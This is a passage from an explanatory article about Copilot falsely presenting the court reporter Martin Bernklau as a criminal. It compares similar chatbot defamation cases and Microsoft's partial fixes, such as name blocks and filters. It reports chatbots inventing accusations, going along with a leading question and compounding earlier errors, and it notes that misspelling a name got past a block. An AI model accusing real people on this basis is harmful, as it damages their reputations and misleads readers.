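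Kalai and colleagues point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient, so a company that made its chatbot decline in all such cases would lose many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Joren and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which a smaller model's output determines whether the main one responds. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%.

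Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, and a theory that puts much of the blame on the field's shared tests is convenient for a company that makes these models. The paper's arithmetic holds regardless, but companies also choose what to train for beyond the tests, and they could penalize some mistakes more than others. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose doesn't do this on its own, since it would deduct the same number of points for a wrong birthday as for a false claim that someone was convicted of child abuse.

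Scoring explains why models guess in general, but whether a chatbot confidently describes a particular stranger or declines to seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. They found patterns that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. When they altered these patterns in a chat model, they changed whether it refused to answer, which shows that the patterns are part of what causes a refusal.

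Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model made by Anthropic, appears to decline questions about people by default, but a familiar name suppresses this response. This works well for the basketball player Michael Jordan, about whom the model has plenty of facts. It works less well when the name is familiar but the model has few facts about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't help write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default, but the model evidently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

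GPT-4 may have seen Bernklau's name in enough bylines over the decades to recognize it, while learning little about him. It might have answered "I don't know" about someone whose name had never appeared in a newspaper. This too is inference, since no one has published such an analysis of the GPT-4 version in Copilot. Passages from the web could also have had the same effect as a familiar name.

### The second question was different

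Bernklau's first message contained only his name and city, so a request for negative material cannot explain the accusation in Copilot's first answer.

His second message asked whether he was really a convicted father, a leading question that introduced the conviction as something to confirm. Copilot could have corrected the assumption, but it went along with it. The tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which AI researchers call sycophancy, may have contributed. But the word "really" suggests doubt, and a reply designed to please him would more naturally have said that he was no criminal.

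The first answer, by now part of the model's input, probably mattered more. To retract the accusation, the model would have had to contradict its previous answer. Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing", in which an early error leads to further ones, among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed. The follow-up may also have set off a new web search. If that search included the words "convicted" and "father", it would have favoured trial reports over arts reviews, giving the model more of the material that caused the original error.

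The wording of the reply supports this reading. Bernklau asked about himself, but by his account Copilot answered in the third person: "Yes, Martin Bernklau really is a father." The reply reads as a continuation of the story about the 54-year-old rather than an answer to the man it describes.

The experiments on search-grounded answers don't cover this situation well. Joren and colleagues removed questions with false premises, which are meant to mislead, from one of their test sets and kept 452 with true premises. They therefore measured error rates on fair questions, and the rates might well be higher for loaded ones like Bernklau's.

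There is better evidence on whether a model can catch its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a test set built around overshadowing. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 20.8% of the answers right on its first attempt. Reviewing and revising its own answers raised this to 23.8%. Writing several answers and choosing the one most consistent with the rest lowered it to 16.4%, possibly because the common pattern had shaped most of the answers in the same way.

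This version of Llama 2 is much weaker than GPT-4, and the test contained no leading questions. Even so, a gain of three points is small for a model that was looking for its own errors, and Bernklau's question did not ask Copilot to look for any. If he had opened a new conversation and asked what Martin Bernklau did for a living, the first answer and the word "convicted" could not have influenced the reply, though the search might still have found the same trial reports.

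## Has the same confusion happened to other people?

Chatbots and automated summaries have also misidentified other people as the accused, including an illustrator, a prosecutor, a whistleblower and a man who asked a question at a public event. The case most like Bernklau's happened at a newspaper in Sydney.

### The designer in Sydney

In 2025 a graphic designer at the Sydney Morning Herald illustrated a story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970, and the newspaper credited the designer by name. Google's AI summaries, which draw on search results as Copilot's answers do, then described the designer as the girl's alleged murderer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) recounts the episode in a commentary on a German court ruling against Google, and adds that Google quickly corrected the error.

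The real suspect's name had come out under parliamentary privilege, which protects members of parliament from legal action over what they say in parliament. That suggests the Herald was not itself free to print the name, so its story probably left it out. If so, the page described an unnamed suspect, as many German trial reports do.

The designer's case doesn't match Bernklau's exactly. The story presumably had a reporter's byline too, so the designer's name was not the only candidate, and UTS doesn't explain why the error fell on the designer and not the reporter. It also doesn't give the search terms. Someone who asks who killed Cheryl Grimmer is asking for a name, and a model that finds no suspect's name in its sources may well give another, whereas someone who types in the designer's name isn't asking for a culprit. Bernklau's query was a name search, but the designer's case could be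 either.

The Sydney case still helps explain where such errors come from. Bernklau had decades of bylines that a language model could have absorbed in training, but the designer's only link to the Grimmer case, as far as UTS describes it, was a credit on a recent story. A model is very unlikely to have picked that up in training, so Google's search almost certainly supplied it. This makes it more plausible that Copilot misread Bernklau's articles, although Google and Microsoft use different systems.

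### Other people given the wrong part

The timing is clearest in a case from Utah. On a Wednesday in September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Hunter Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting. CBS News found that late on Thursday evening, a search for Kozak's name produced a Google AI Overview (the summary that sometimes appears above the search results) that identified him as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. By the time Utah's governor named the actual suspect on Friday morning, the false statement no longer appeared for the same search.

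No model could have learned about the killing in training within a day and a half, so the overview must have relied on web pages. Google's spokesperson told CBS News that its systems might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context", which is close to the explanation that Copilot misread articles. But many social media posts accused people who had nothing to do with the shooting. If some of those posts accused Kozak, the overview may have repeated a rumour instead of misreading a news report.

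In an earlier case, from 2023, ChatGPT described Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, as a convicted criminal, when he had in fact uncovered criminal wrongdoing at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024) report in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*, an article for ABC Radio National, that Hood began legal action against OpenAI but later dropped it because of the enormous cost. ChatGPT did not normally search the web in early 2023, so the model most likely failed to retain his role in the scandal from its training. The Hood and Kozak cases suggest that role confusion can arise from either training or web search, which is a reason not to rule out Thorne's explanation for Bernklau.

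heise online had warned that judges and lawyers ran the same risk as Bernklau. In the same year as his case, it happened to a prosecutor. Hoodline, a news site that uses AI to write local stories, named the district attorney of San Mateo in California as a murder suspect, according to Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* (2024). A district attorney is the official who brings the charges. Nobody had to type a query for this one, because Hoodline published the claim as an article.

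A fifth case rests on one side's allegations. Jimmy Keene, an American serving ten years for drug dealing, helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer and later wrote a memoir about it, which became a television series. *From Prison to Helping the FBI to an Apple TV Miniseries* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his complaint against Google. He says that in May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole for murdering three women. One answer cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article about him contained no such statement. He also says that Google apologised twice and that false statements continued to appear for at least two months.

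If the complaint is accurate, Google put Keene in the role of the killer he had helped to convict. His case is weaker evidence of this confusion than the others, though, because he had been in prison himself. A model could have greatly exaggerated his own conviction without mixing in details about the other man.

| Person | Real role | Role assigned | Did the sources name the accused? | Did the query ask for a culprit? |
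|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau, 2024 | Court reporter | Child abuser, fraudster and others | Probably not, given German press custom | No, he typed a name and a city |
| Sydney designer, 2025 | Illustrator of the story | Alleged murderer | Probably not | Unclear |
| Hunter Kozak, 2025 | Last person to question the victim | Person of interest to the FBI | No, officials had not yet announced the name | No, the search was for his name |
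| San Mateo district attorney, 2024 | Prosecutor | Murder suspect | Unclear | There was no query |
| Brian Hood, 2023 | Whistleblower | Convicted criminal | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jimmy Keene, 2025 (alleged) | FBI helper, himself convicted of drug dealing | Murderer serving life | Very likely, since the killer is central to his story | Probably not; one question was about his net worth |

In the first three cases, the accused person's name was missing, or probably missing, from the sources. This fits the idea that a model attributes the crime to whichever full name appears on the page. Keene's case doesn't fit, since accounts of his work for the FBI would hardly make sense without identifying the killer.

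Role confusion can also occur when both names are present. After a Boeing aircraft crashed in June 2025, a Google AI Overview blamed Airbus, even though both companies were named on the page. The AI Incident Database traces the error to summaries that mixed up references to Airbus as Boeing's competitor. In experiments by Denning and colleagues, swapping who did what made little difference to a model's internal activity, so we would expect some errors of this kind. A missing name may therefore make role confusion more likely without being necessary for it.

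In the cases where the query is known, the user had not asked who committed a crime. People look up a name because they are about to hire, meet or rent a flat to someone, so a false accusation can do the most damage in these searches.

### Errors that look similar

Many false accusations by chatbots are not role confusion. In role confusion, the event took place and the named person had something to do with it, so checking both facts helps to tell the cases apart.

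An answer about a doctor in Aachen, Germany, fails the second check. He was a chief physician and professor of neuroradiology until late June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that when people searched for why he had left, Google's AI Mode responded with a serious criminal allegation. When they followed up with terms like "suspension" and "court proceedings", it wrote several paragraphs about a legal aftermath. The proceedings were real but concerned another former professor. On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen confirmed the mix-up from its own records and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims.

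The follow-up searches in Aachen resemble Bernklau's second question because words about wrongdoing brought out more of the accusation, but the underlying error is different. Search Engine Journal nevertheless treats Aachen, Bernklau and a case about two Munich publishers as the same failure, which it calls entity conflation, where a system merges two people or companies into one. Its writer expects search companies to respond by relying more on records that distinguish similar people. Such records would probably have helped the doctor. They would have helped Bernklau less, since his case involved no namesake, unless they also listed his occupation and the system weighted it heavily.

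A shared name is the most familiar cause of mistaken identity. In July 2025 the American columnist Dave Barry read in a Google answer that he had died the previous November. PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* attributes the error to confusion with a political activist of the same name from Dorchester. But that man died in 2016, so the answer seems to have combined a mistaken identity with an invented date.

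Mistaken identity can be as damaging as role confusion. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in 2025 after, by his account, a Google summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The press attributed the error to a mix-up with someone else. He has since sued Google, according to Search Engine Journal.

Other accusations seem to have no source. In a lawsuit that reached an American federal court in May 2026, a Utah man says that allegations of sex crimes against him appeared only in Google's AI Overview, not on any web page behind it. The activist Robby Starbuck makes a similar claim in his lawsuit over false statements from several Google models that linked him to sexual assault and extremism, which the AI Incident Database records as *Incident 1248*. The case of the radio host Mark Walters probably belongs here too. ChatGPT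 connected him with an embezzlement case in which, Thorne told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, he was not involved "in any way".

The Utah complaint, which no court has yet tested, also alleges that other people acted on the false answer. The coverage of Bernklau doesn't report anything similar. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), strangers confronted the man in shops, clients cancelled contracts, and his house cleaners stopped coming when their mother heard the story.

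It is hard to prove that an accusation has no source. A plaintiff can show that he searched and found nothing, but the model may have drawn on a page he missed or thought irrelevant. Bernklau recognised his own trial reports in Copilot's answers, but a witness named in a single old article about a trial might not make the connection and would reasonably conclude that the chatbot had made everything up. Some of the apparent inventions could therefore be role confusion that nobody has recognised.

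Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods that people started. After Kirk's death, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the gunman and wrongly credited the claim to CNN and the New York Times. Thousands of social media posts also called him the culprit. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) attributes such errors to chatbots repeating the false conclusions that people reach in the rush after breaking news. The banker had no connection with the event, so his case was not one of role confusion.

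In January 2026 a newspaper publisher may have been in Bernklau's position. After an immigration agent shot a woman dead in Minneapolis, social media users circulated an image of the agent's supposed face, apparently made by Grok, together with the name Steve Grove. A man of that name publishes the Minnesota Star Tribune, the city's main newspaper. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes the origin of the name as unclear, and at least one other Steve Grove, who owned a gun shop in Missouri, also received abuse. The rumour could have started with a person just as easily as with a chatbot that mistook the publisher for the subject of his paper's reporting.

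### How often does it happen?

No known study has measured how often chatbots make this mistake. Thorne told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that there were probably many more examples "just waiting to be discovered", which is a reasonable but untested guess.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because the people affected were unusually able to draw attention to the errors. Bernklau knew how to interest a broadcaster, the designer worked for a large newspaper, Hood was a mayor, and Keene could afford a lawsuit. A juror or witness in the same situation might never search for their own name, and might have nobody to tell if they did. The true number of cases is therefore likely higher than the published number, perhaps much higher. That many of the known cases involve journalists is only weak evidence that journalists are at special risk, since they are well placed to get such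 an error into the news.

The best-known general error rates come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Radiodays Europe reports that there were 30 core questions. In June and July 2025, journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

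They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, or 81% if minor problems are included. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with significant problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 20% of answers contained hallucinated details or outdated information. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Most of these concerned sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72% of Gemini's answers and in less than 25% of each other assistant's.

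The comparable share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the new study, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

These percentages don't measure how likely a chatbot is to call a reporter a criminal. The journalists asked common news questions, and DW gives "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" as an example. Thousands of articles cover a topic like that, and the people in it are heads of government whose roles are hard to mistake. A query like Bernklau's is about someone who appears online mostly in bylines. A chatbot could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

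The scoring has no separate category for this error either. A reviewer would presumably have marked an answer that swapped a prosecutor and a defendant as inaccurate, just like one with an out-of-date statistic. About 600 of the 3,000 answers had significant accuracy problems, but the headline figures don't show whether any of those involved a person's role. The largest category, sourcing, includes answers that were entirely true but credited to the wrong outlet.

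Most of the study's 3,000 answers presumably addressed the same 30 core questions in different languages, so they covered far fewer than 3,000 separate stories. If none of the questions was likely to trigger the mistake, repeating them would not reveal it.

A newer estimate for Google has a similar limitation. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, cites work by the New York Times and the company Oumi. Using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, they judged roughly 9–15% of AI Overviews to be wrong or unsupported. Google told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that some of SimpleQA's answers were wrong, that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and that the questions were unlike what people type into Google. Google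 has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its last objection matters here because a set of trivia questions contains very few searches for a neighbour's name.

### A test that would count it

A proper measurement would start from people rather than news topics. Researchers could take a few years of crime coverage from several newspapers and randomly sample the people it names in innocent roles, such as reporters, illustrators, lawyers, judges, police officers and witnesses. They would record each person's real role before asking any chatbot. Sports reporters from the same newspapers would make a good comparison group. If chatbots accused them of crimes about as often, the cause would have to be something other than closeness to crime stories.

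The main query should contain only a name and a town, as Bernklau's did. A second version could ask who committed a particular crime, and a third could ask whether the person was really convicted of it. Comparing the three would show how much the wording affects the answers. The wording is worth varying because the EBU and BBC list sensitivity to it, including sycophancy, as a type of error in the toolkit that accompanies their study.

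People would have to check each accusation against the articles, using the distinctions above. They should count namesakes, invented accusations and refusals separately. Refusals matter because a chatbot that declined to discuss anyone would never make this mistake but would also be useless. If the sample included both countries where newspapers name defendants and countries where they don't, researchers could also test whether a missing name makes the error more likely.

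The sample would have to be large. Suppose a chatbot describes the person as the accused in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that *n* independent answers contain no such error is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3,000. A study with 3,000 people would therefore probably find at least one case, but only about three on average. That would be enough to show that the problem exists, but finding out whether one chatbot is worse than another would take tens of thousands of answers or a sample of people at higher risk.

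An average error rate could also mislead, because the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Copilot repeatedly described Bernklau as a criminal over months, while it may never have given a false answer about most court reporters. An error rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every reporter faces a small risk with each search, or that one reporter in 1,000 gets a false accusation nearly every time. To tell which, researchers would have to ask a chatbot about each person many times over several weeks, and report both how many people ever got a false accusation and how often those people got one.

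Such a test would produce false accusations against real people, possibly along with their addresses, so the researchers would need consent or would have to handle the results very carefully. A newspaper could avoid most of this difficulty by starting with its own staff. If it asked four chatbots about each of 50 willing reporters once a day for two weeks, it would have 2,800 answers. Fifty people would be too few to estimate a general rate, but each reporter would find out what the chatbots wrote about them.

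## What did Microsoft do, and why did the false answers return?

Between the summer and November of 2024, Copilot's answers about Bernklau changed several times. The false stories disappeared, then returned about three days later. Copilot later gave an accurate account of the affair, and finally it gave no answer at all. Microsoft has not said what it changed each time. Outsiders can explain how each kind of fix generally works, but they can only infer which ones the company used.

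### Three days without the stories

The stories initially disappeared after a data-protection officer contacted Microsoft. A few days later, heise online reports, the chatbot repeated the same false allegations. The Decoder says Microsoft tried to remove the false "entries" but succeeded only temporarily. The word "entries" misleadingly suggests a record about Bernklau that someone could delete. Copilot writes each answer anew, so the same conditions may have kept producing the accusation without any stored record of it.

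The order of events isn't entirely clear. Bernklau told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that he wrote to the prosecutor and the data-protection officer, and decided to go public because neither responded for weeks. Yet SWR's film already covers the officer's contact with Microsoft and the return of the false answers. Both accounts can be right if the officer acted after Bernklau approached the press but before SWR broadcast its film. In that case, Microsoft may have heard from the authority and from journalists at about the same time, so it would be hard to know which prompted the first fix.

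One quick option for Microsoft was to remove Bernklau's trial reports from Bing's results for his name, so that Bing no longer passed them to the language model. Search companies can remove particular pages in this way, and heise online mentions that Google offers this. If the model was misreading those reports, the accusations would have stopped at once.

The false answers could also have returned quickly. Suppose an engineer stops the barn fire article by Jonas Ahlfeld, the invented reporter, from appearing in searches for his name. A week later, Bing indexes a second copy at a different address in the newspaper's archive, and the model receives the same three sentences as before. Or a user types "Ahlfeld court Tübingen", and the suppression doesn't apply because it covers only searches for the full name. Copilot may add words to a prompt before it searches, so the search can change even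 when the user types the same thing twice. Bernklau covered trials for decades, so an engineer would have had a great many pages to find.

Microsoft could instead have filtered the finished answers, for example by withholding any that contained both Bernklau's name and the word "abuse". Such a filter works whether the accusation comes from a web page or from training, but only if someone chooses the right words. A filter written for the child-abuse story would let through the one about the undertaker, and a list of English words would miss a German answer. A longer list would catch more false answers but also block more true ones, and the word "abuse" alone would already block "Bernklau reported on abuse trials".

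A filter that stops most false answers can still look broken to the person it is meant to protect. If Copilot would otherwise give a false answer every time, and the filter independently stops 95% of them, someone who repeats the query 20 times still has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bernklau had good reason to keep checking, while most other people would look him up only once.

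An update can also undo a fix, since a new version of the model might phrase the accusation in words that the filter doesn't cover. Or an engineer may have set a temporary block that expired. No public information shows which explanation is right. But the film describes the same stories coming back, so whatever had produced them was probably still in place during the three days when they stopped appearing.

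### What the company told Bernklau and the press

Microsoft's known statements to the press about the case are brief. It referred SWR to its terms of use. Thorne reports in Nieman Lab that the company also said it continuously incorporates user feedback and rolls out updates to improve its responses. That reply could apply to any complaint about Copilot's answers, and it doesn't explain why the false stories came back.

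Bernklau's lawyer also sent a cease-and-desist demand. "But there was no reaction by Microsoft," Bernklau told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick. In Germany, such a letter usually asks the recipient to promise not to repeat a statement and to pay a penalty for each breach. Microsoft would have had good reason not to sign, because the stories had already returned once and it could hardly be sure they wouldn't return again, but whether this was its motive is speculation.

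The product kept changing all the same. Whether the letter had any part in that is unknown.

### The corrected answer

Copilot was already describing the accusations as an error when The Decoder tested it in August. Its answer of 22 September, which Nieman Lab shows, also described the error and cleared the reporter. Thorne says Microsoft had "engineered an automatic response" for questions about the case.

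Companies commonly build one in two ways. They can write a fixed text that the system displays whenever a prompt contains a certain name, without involving the language model. Or they can add a note to the model's standing instructions, such as "Martin Bernklau is a journalist; earlier claims that he committed crimes were false", and let the model write the answer. A fixed text is safer because its wording can't change, but it doesn't help with questions that its writer didn't foresee. The note works for more questions, but the model can still misinterpret it or give it too little weight.

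Thorne doesn't say how he knows that Microsoft prepared the reply, and ordinary web search could have produced much the same result. The answers The Decoder got from Copilot and Perplexity both drew on SWR's report, and Microsoft doesn't run Perplexity. One forum user got an accurate account of the affair from Copilot after misspelling the surname with an extra "e". A rule based on the correct spelling should not have matched that prompt, so the answer probably came from a search.

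If so, the journalists who covered the error did much to correct it. Their articles were the first prominent pages to name Bernklau and state his role plainly, so the model would have been very unlikely to confuse him with the defendant in them. Microsoft may also have added a prepared reply. Asking the same question 20 times would have given a good indication of this, because a prepared reply is identical each time.

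Most people, such as a juror whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, are unlikely to get news coverage that corrects the error. Even with coverage, the correction may not last, because Bing considers how recent a page is when ranking results. Old news stories can therefore drop down the results while the trial reports stay online.

It also didn't restore what Bernklau had before. A reader who looked him up in September learned that he was innocent of child abuse, which was much better than being told he was guilty but still linked his name to the crime.

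### No answer at all

By early November, Bernklau had told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that his name was completely blocked on Copilot and other AI tools such as ChatGPT. He believed the companies had blocked it because they couldn't remove the false information from their models.

His explanation is plausible. In August, heise online had written that providers such as OpenAI and Microsoft could not directly correct a language model's statements about a person and could only filter or block data about whoever complained. It reported that, according to OpenAI, this would affect everything about the person, not just the false part. The forum user who misspelled the surname also presented the misspelling as a way to get Copilot to answer, which suggests that the correct spelling no longer worked. But neither company is known to have confirmed a block on Bernklau's name.

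A name block is a filter that makes a chatbot refuse or cut off any answer about a given name. It needs only a list of names and a rule that compares them with the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both. It is more robust than the other quick fixes because, as long as the name appears and the rule stays in place, it works whichever page Bing finds, however the model phrases the accusation, and even if the company has replaced the model. But a user can get around it by mistyping the name or by asking about "the Tübingen court reporter whom Copilot accused".

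Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Many people reproduced these failures, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT had filters for certain names. This doesn't confirm that it filtered Bernklau's name, but it makes his account of ChatGPT easier to believe.

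The ChatGPT episode also shows that blocking a name can harm other people who share it. Many people are called David Mayer, and a filter that compares letters can't tell them apart. Bernklau's name is much rarer, so a block on it would affect few other people, but it would affect his own work more. Someone who asks Copilot for reviews of a concert in Tübingen may get an answer that leaves his out or stops at his name. If the rule covers every answer, the chatbot might also be unable to summarise an article with his byline, even when the user pastes in the whole text.

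A block is still the right first step when a false accusation is this serious and includes a home address, because giving no answer is better than repeating it. But it is a poor permanent fix, because a journalist depends on people finding his work, and Bernklau had done nothing to justify being removed from Copilot.

A narrower rule would preserve more of Copilot's answers by withholding only statements that a private person has committed a crime, unless a web page supplied to the model clearly supports them. Because this rule needs no list of names, it would also protect people who have never complained. But a program would have to decide whether the page supports the statement, and if that program is another language model, it might misread a byline in the same way.

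### Would removing his byline have worked?

Thorne argues that to fix the problem permanently, Copilot would have to remove Bernklau's name as the author of the articles, which would break the connection between him and the crimes. But his name appears both in the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 and in the web pages that Bing finds.

To remove the bylines' effect on the model, OpenAI would have to delete them from the training text and train the model again, because a trained model holds no separate copy of each article that someone could correct. A company would be very unlikely to do that for one person. Deleting the bylines before training the next model would cost far less but wouldn't change the current one. And if Copilot was misreading web pages, as seems more likely, Bing would still find the bylines the next time it searched for the reporter's name.

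Newspapers could instead remove Bernklau's name from their web pages. Bing would then be much less likely to return an old trial report when someone searched for him. But copies elsewhere would keep the byline, the model would keep whatever it had learned, and Bernklau would lose credit for decades of work to protect himself from a mistake he didn't make.

The corrected answers are good evidence that Thorne's claim is too strong. In August 2024 Copilot described Bernklau correctly, even though his bylines were presumably still in GPT-4's training text and on the web. So a correct answer doesn't require removing the name. But the answers might not have stayed correct for years, so Thorne may have a point about permanence.

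Researchers have developed ways to change a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In one of these, model editing, they look for the numbers in the model that most affect how it completes a phrase such as "Martin Bernklau is a", and adjust them until "journalist" becomes the likely continuation. They then have to test the edit, because an adjustment that is too small won't hold when someone words the question differently, and one that is too broad will change answers about other people.

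Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. A common method is to train the model further so that the unwanted text becomes less likely, while also training it on ordinary text so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. It is hard to establish that the information is gone, because a model may stop producing a sentence in response to test questions but still produce it when someone asks in another language or after further training.

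Neither method suits this error very well, because both work best on a specific false or unwanted statement. Bernklau's articles were true, and GPT-4 may never have learned a sentence that called him a criminal. If engineers made it forget the articles, it would also forget that he was a reporter. That might help, because experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. But Copilot could still find a trial report on the web and misread it. An edit would also apply only to that version of the model, so Microsoft or OpenAI would have to repeat it each time they replaced the model, and every other company would have to edit its own.

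Adding information may be more promising than removing it. heise online points out that giving the system the original newspaper articles would not correct the error, which makes sense if the system misread those articles. SWR's report was different because it explained who Bernklau was. Search companies could supply similar information automatically by passing the author's name to the model in a separate field marked "author", instead of leaving it unlabelled at the top of the text. The model might still ignore the label, but this would address the likely cause for every reporter at once, without removing their bylines.

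### "For entertainment purposes"

Microsoft referred SWR to terms of use stating that its services "are for entertainment purposes", a description of Copilot that has since become well known. This wording almost certainly applied in the summer of 2024, because all the older Copilot terms in Microsoft's archive include it, although the archive, titled *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, doesn't date each version. Microsoft (2025) rewrote the document as the *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use*, which took effect on 24 October 2025.

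| Subject | Older Copilot terms, including those of 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "for entertainment purposes" | "for entertainment purposes only" |
| Advice | Users should not use it "for advice of any kind" | Users should not rely on it "for important advice" |
| Defamation | No guarantee that users can reuse the material without defaming someone | No promise that Copilot's responses won't defame someone |
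| Reporting problems | At first, a form for appeals against suspension; later, also a way to report illegal content | A page for legal concerns about Copilot's answers, as well as a feedback button |

The change to the passage on defamation is the most relevant to Bernklau. Microsoft's older terms covered the user's "subsequent use" of what Copilot produced, as if the risk began when someone copied an answer into an article. In the new terms, Microsoft acknowledges that an answer may itself be defamatory. The new wording describes Bernklau's situation much better, though there is no sign that his case prompted the change.

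Both versions also forbid users to violate other people's privacy with Copilot, for instance by sharing private information about them. These rules apply to users, but in Bernklau's case Copilot itself supplied the private details.

Microsoft wrote the terms for people who use Copilot. Bernklau had used it, so a court might have to consider whether the terms affect his claim. But Copilot can also give false answers about people who have never used it.

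In early April 2026, social media users noticed the sentence about entertainment. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) says that other AI companies tell users to double-check answers, but that Microsoft's wording goes quite a bit further. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* compares the wording with the terms of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which warn of errors without calling the products entertainment. The German article *Microsoft Copilot*, on the technology site ifun, accepts that software makers often exclude liability, but argues that the exclusion matters more when they sell a chatbot as a work tool.

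Some of the mockery was unfair. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that individuals and businesses have different terms, and the phrase doesn't apply to everyone. The October 2025 terms generally exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into the company's office software, but Bernklau had used the consumer chatbot.

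Microsoft said the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot launched as a search companion in Bing, and that it would change the wording in its next update. It gave this statement to Windows Latest and, according to ITPro, to PCMag. Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026) reported on 10 April that the sentence was still on the company's website.

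The phrase dates from 2023, but Microsoft rewrote the terms less than six months before the dispute and added the word "only" at that point. Even with the explanation, the description doesn't fit the earlier product. Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024) presented it as a web search experience that summarised search results, and people generally search the web to find things out. Bernklau used Copilot this way a few months later.

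A later copy of Microsoft's archive lists the October 2025 terms as a past version, which suggests that a newer document has replaced them. Dropping the word "entertainment" would bring the terms closer to how Microsoft advertises Copilot, but it wouldn't make Copilot's answers more accurate.

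## Why did the prosecutor and the data-protection authorities do so little?

The public prosecutor in Tübingen rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because, according to The Decoder's summary, no real person had made the accusations. The data-protection authority that took up the case contacted Microsoft, and the false answers disappeared for about three days. There is no sign that a fine, an order or a published decision followed. The prosecutor had a fairly good reason to stop, at least for the answers Copilot gave before anyone warned Microsoft. The authority's restraint is harder to explain, because the GDPR applies to false statements about people whether or not anyone intended them.

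### No author, no offence

heise online and Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity* give the prosecutor's reason in almost the same words, and all three outlets took it from SWR. The decision itself isn't public, so it is unclear whether the prosecutor also considered Microsoft's employees. Futurism says the complaint was for slander, which could be a loose translation of any of three offences in the German Criminal Code.

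| Offence | What the person must have done | What the person must have known | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (section 185) | Expressed contempt for someone | That the words were insulting | One year, or two for a public insult |
| Defamation (section 186) | Told others a damaging fact that nobody can prove true | That it was damaging and would reach others, but not that it was false | One year, or two for a public statement |
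| Slander (section 187) | Told others a damaging fact that is untrue | That it was untrue | Two years, or five for a public statement |

Copilot can't commit any of these offences, since only a human being can. Germany has no criminal liability for companies either. An authority can fine a company over an offence, but only if one of its managers committed it.

Nobody at Microsoft wrote that Bernklau had abused children, and the engineers who built Copilot had probably never heard of him. They knew that Copilot made mistakes, but a general awareness that it might defame somebody is most likely too vague to count as intent, and carelessness isn't enough for any of the three offences. The prosecutor's conclusion therefore looks right for the earliest answers, even if the reported reason is rather short.

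The position changed once the data-protection officer contacted Microsoft, because an employee there had then been told that the stories were false. That could satisfy the knowledge requirement for slander, and defamation has no such requirement. For the rest of the offence, it is enough that the employee thinks Copilot may well repeat the stories to other people and accepts that it will.

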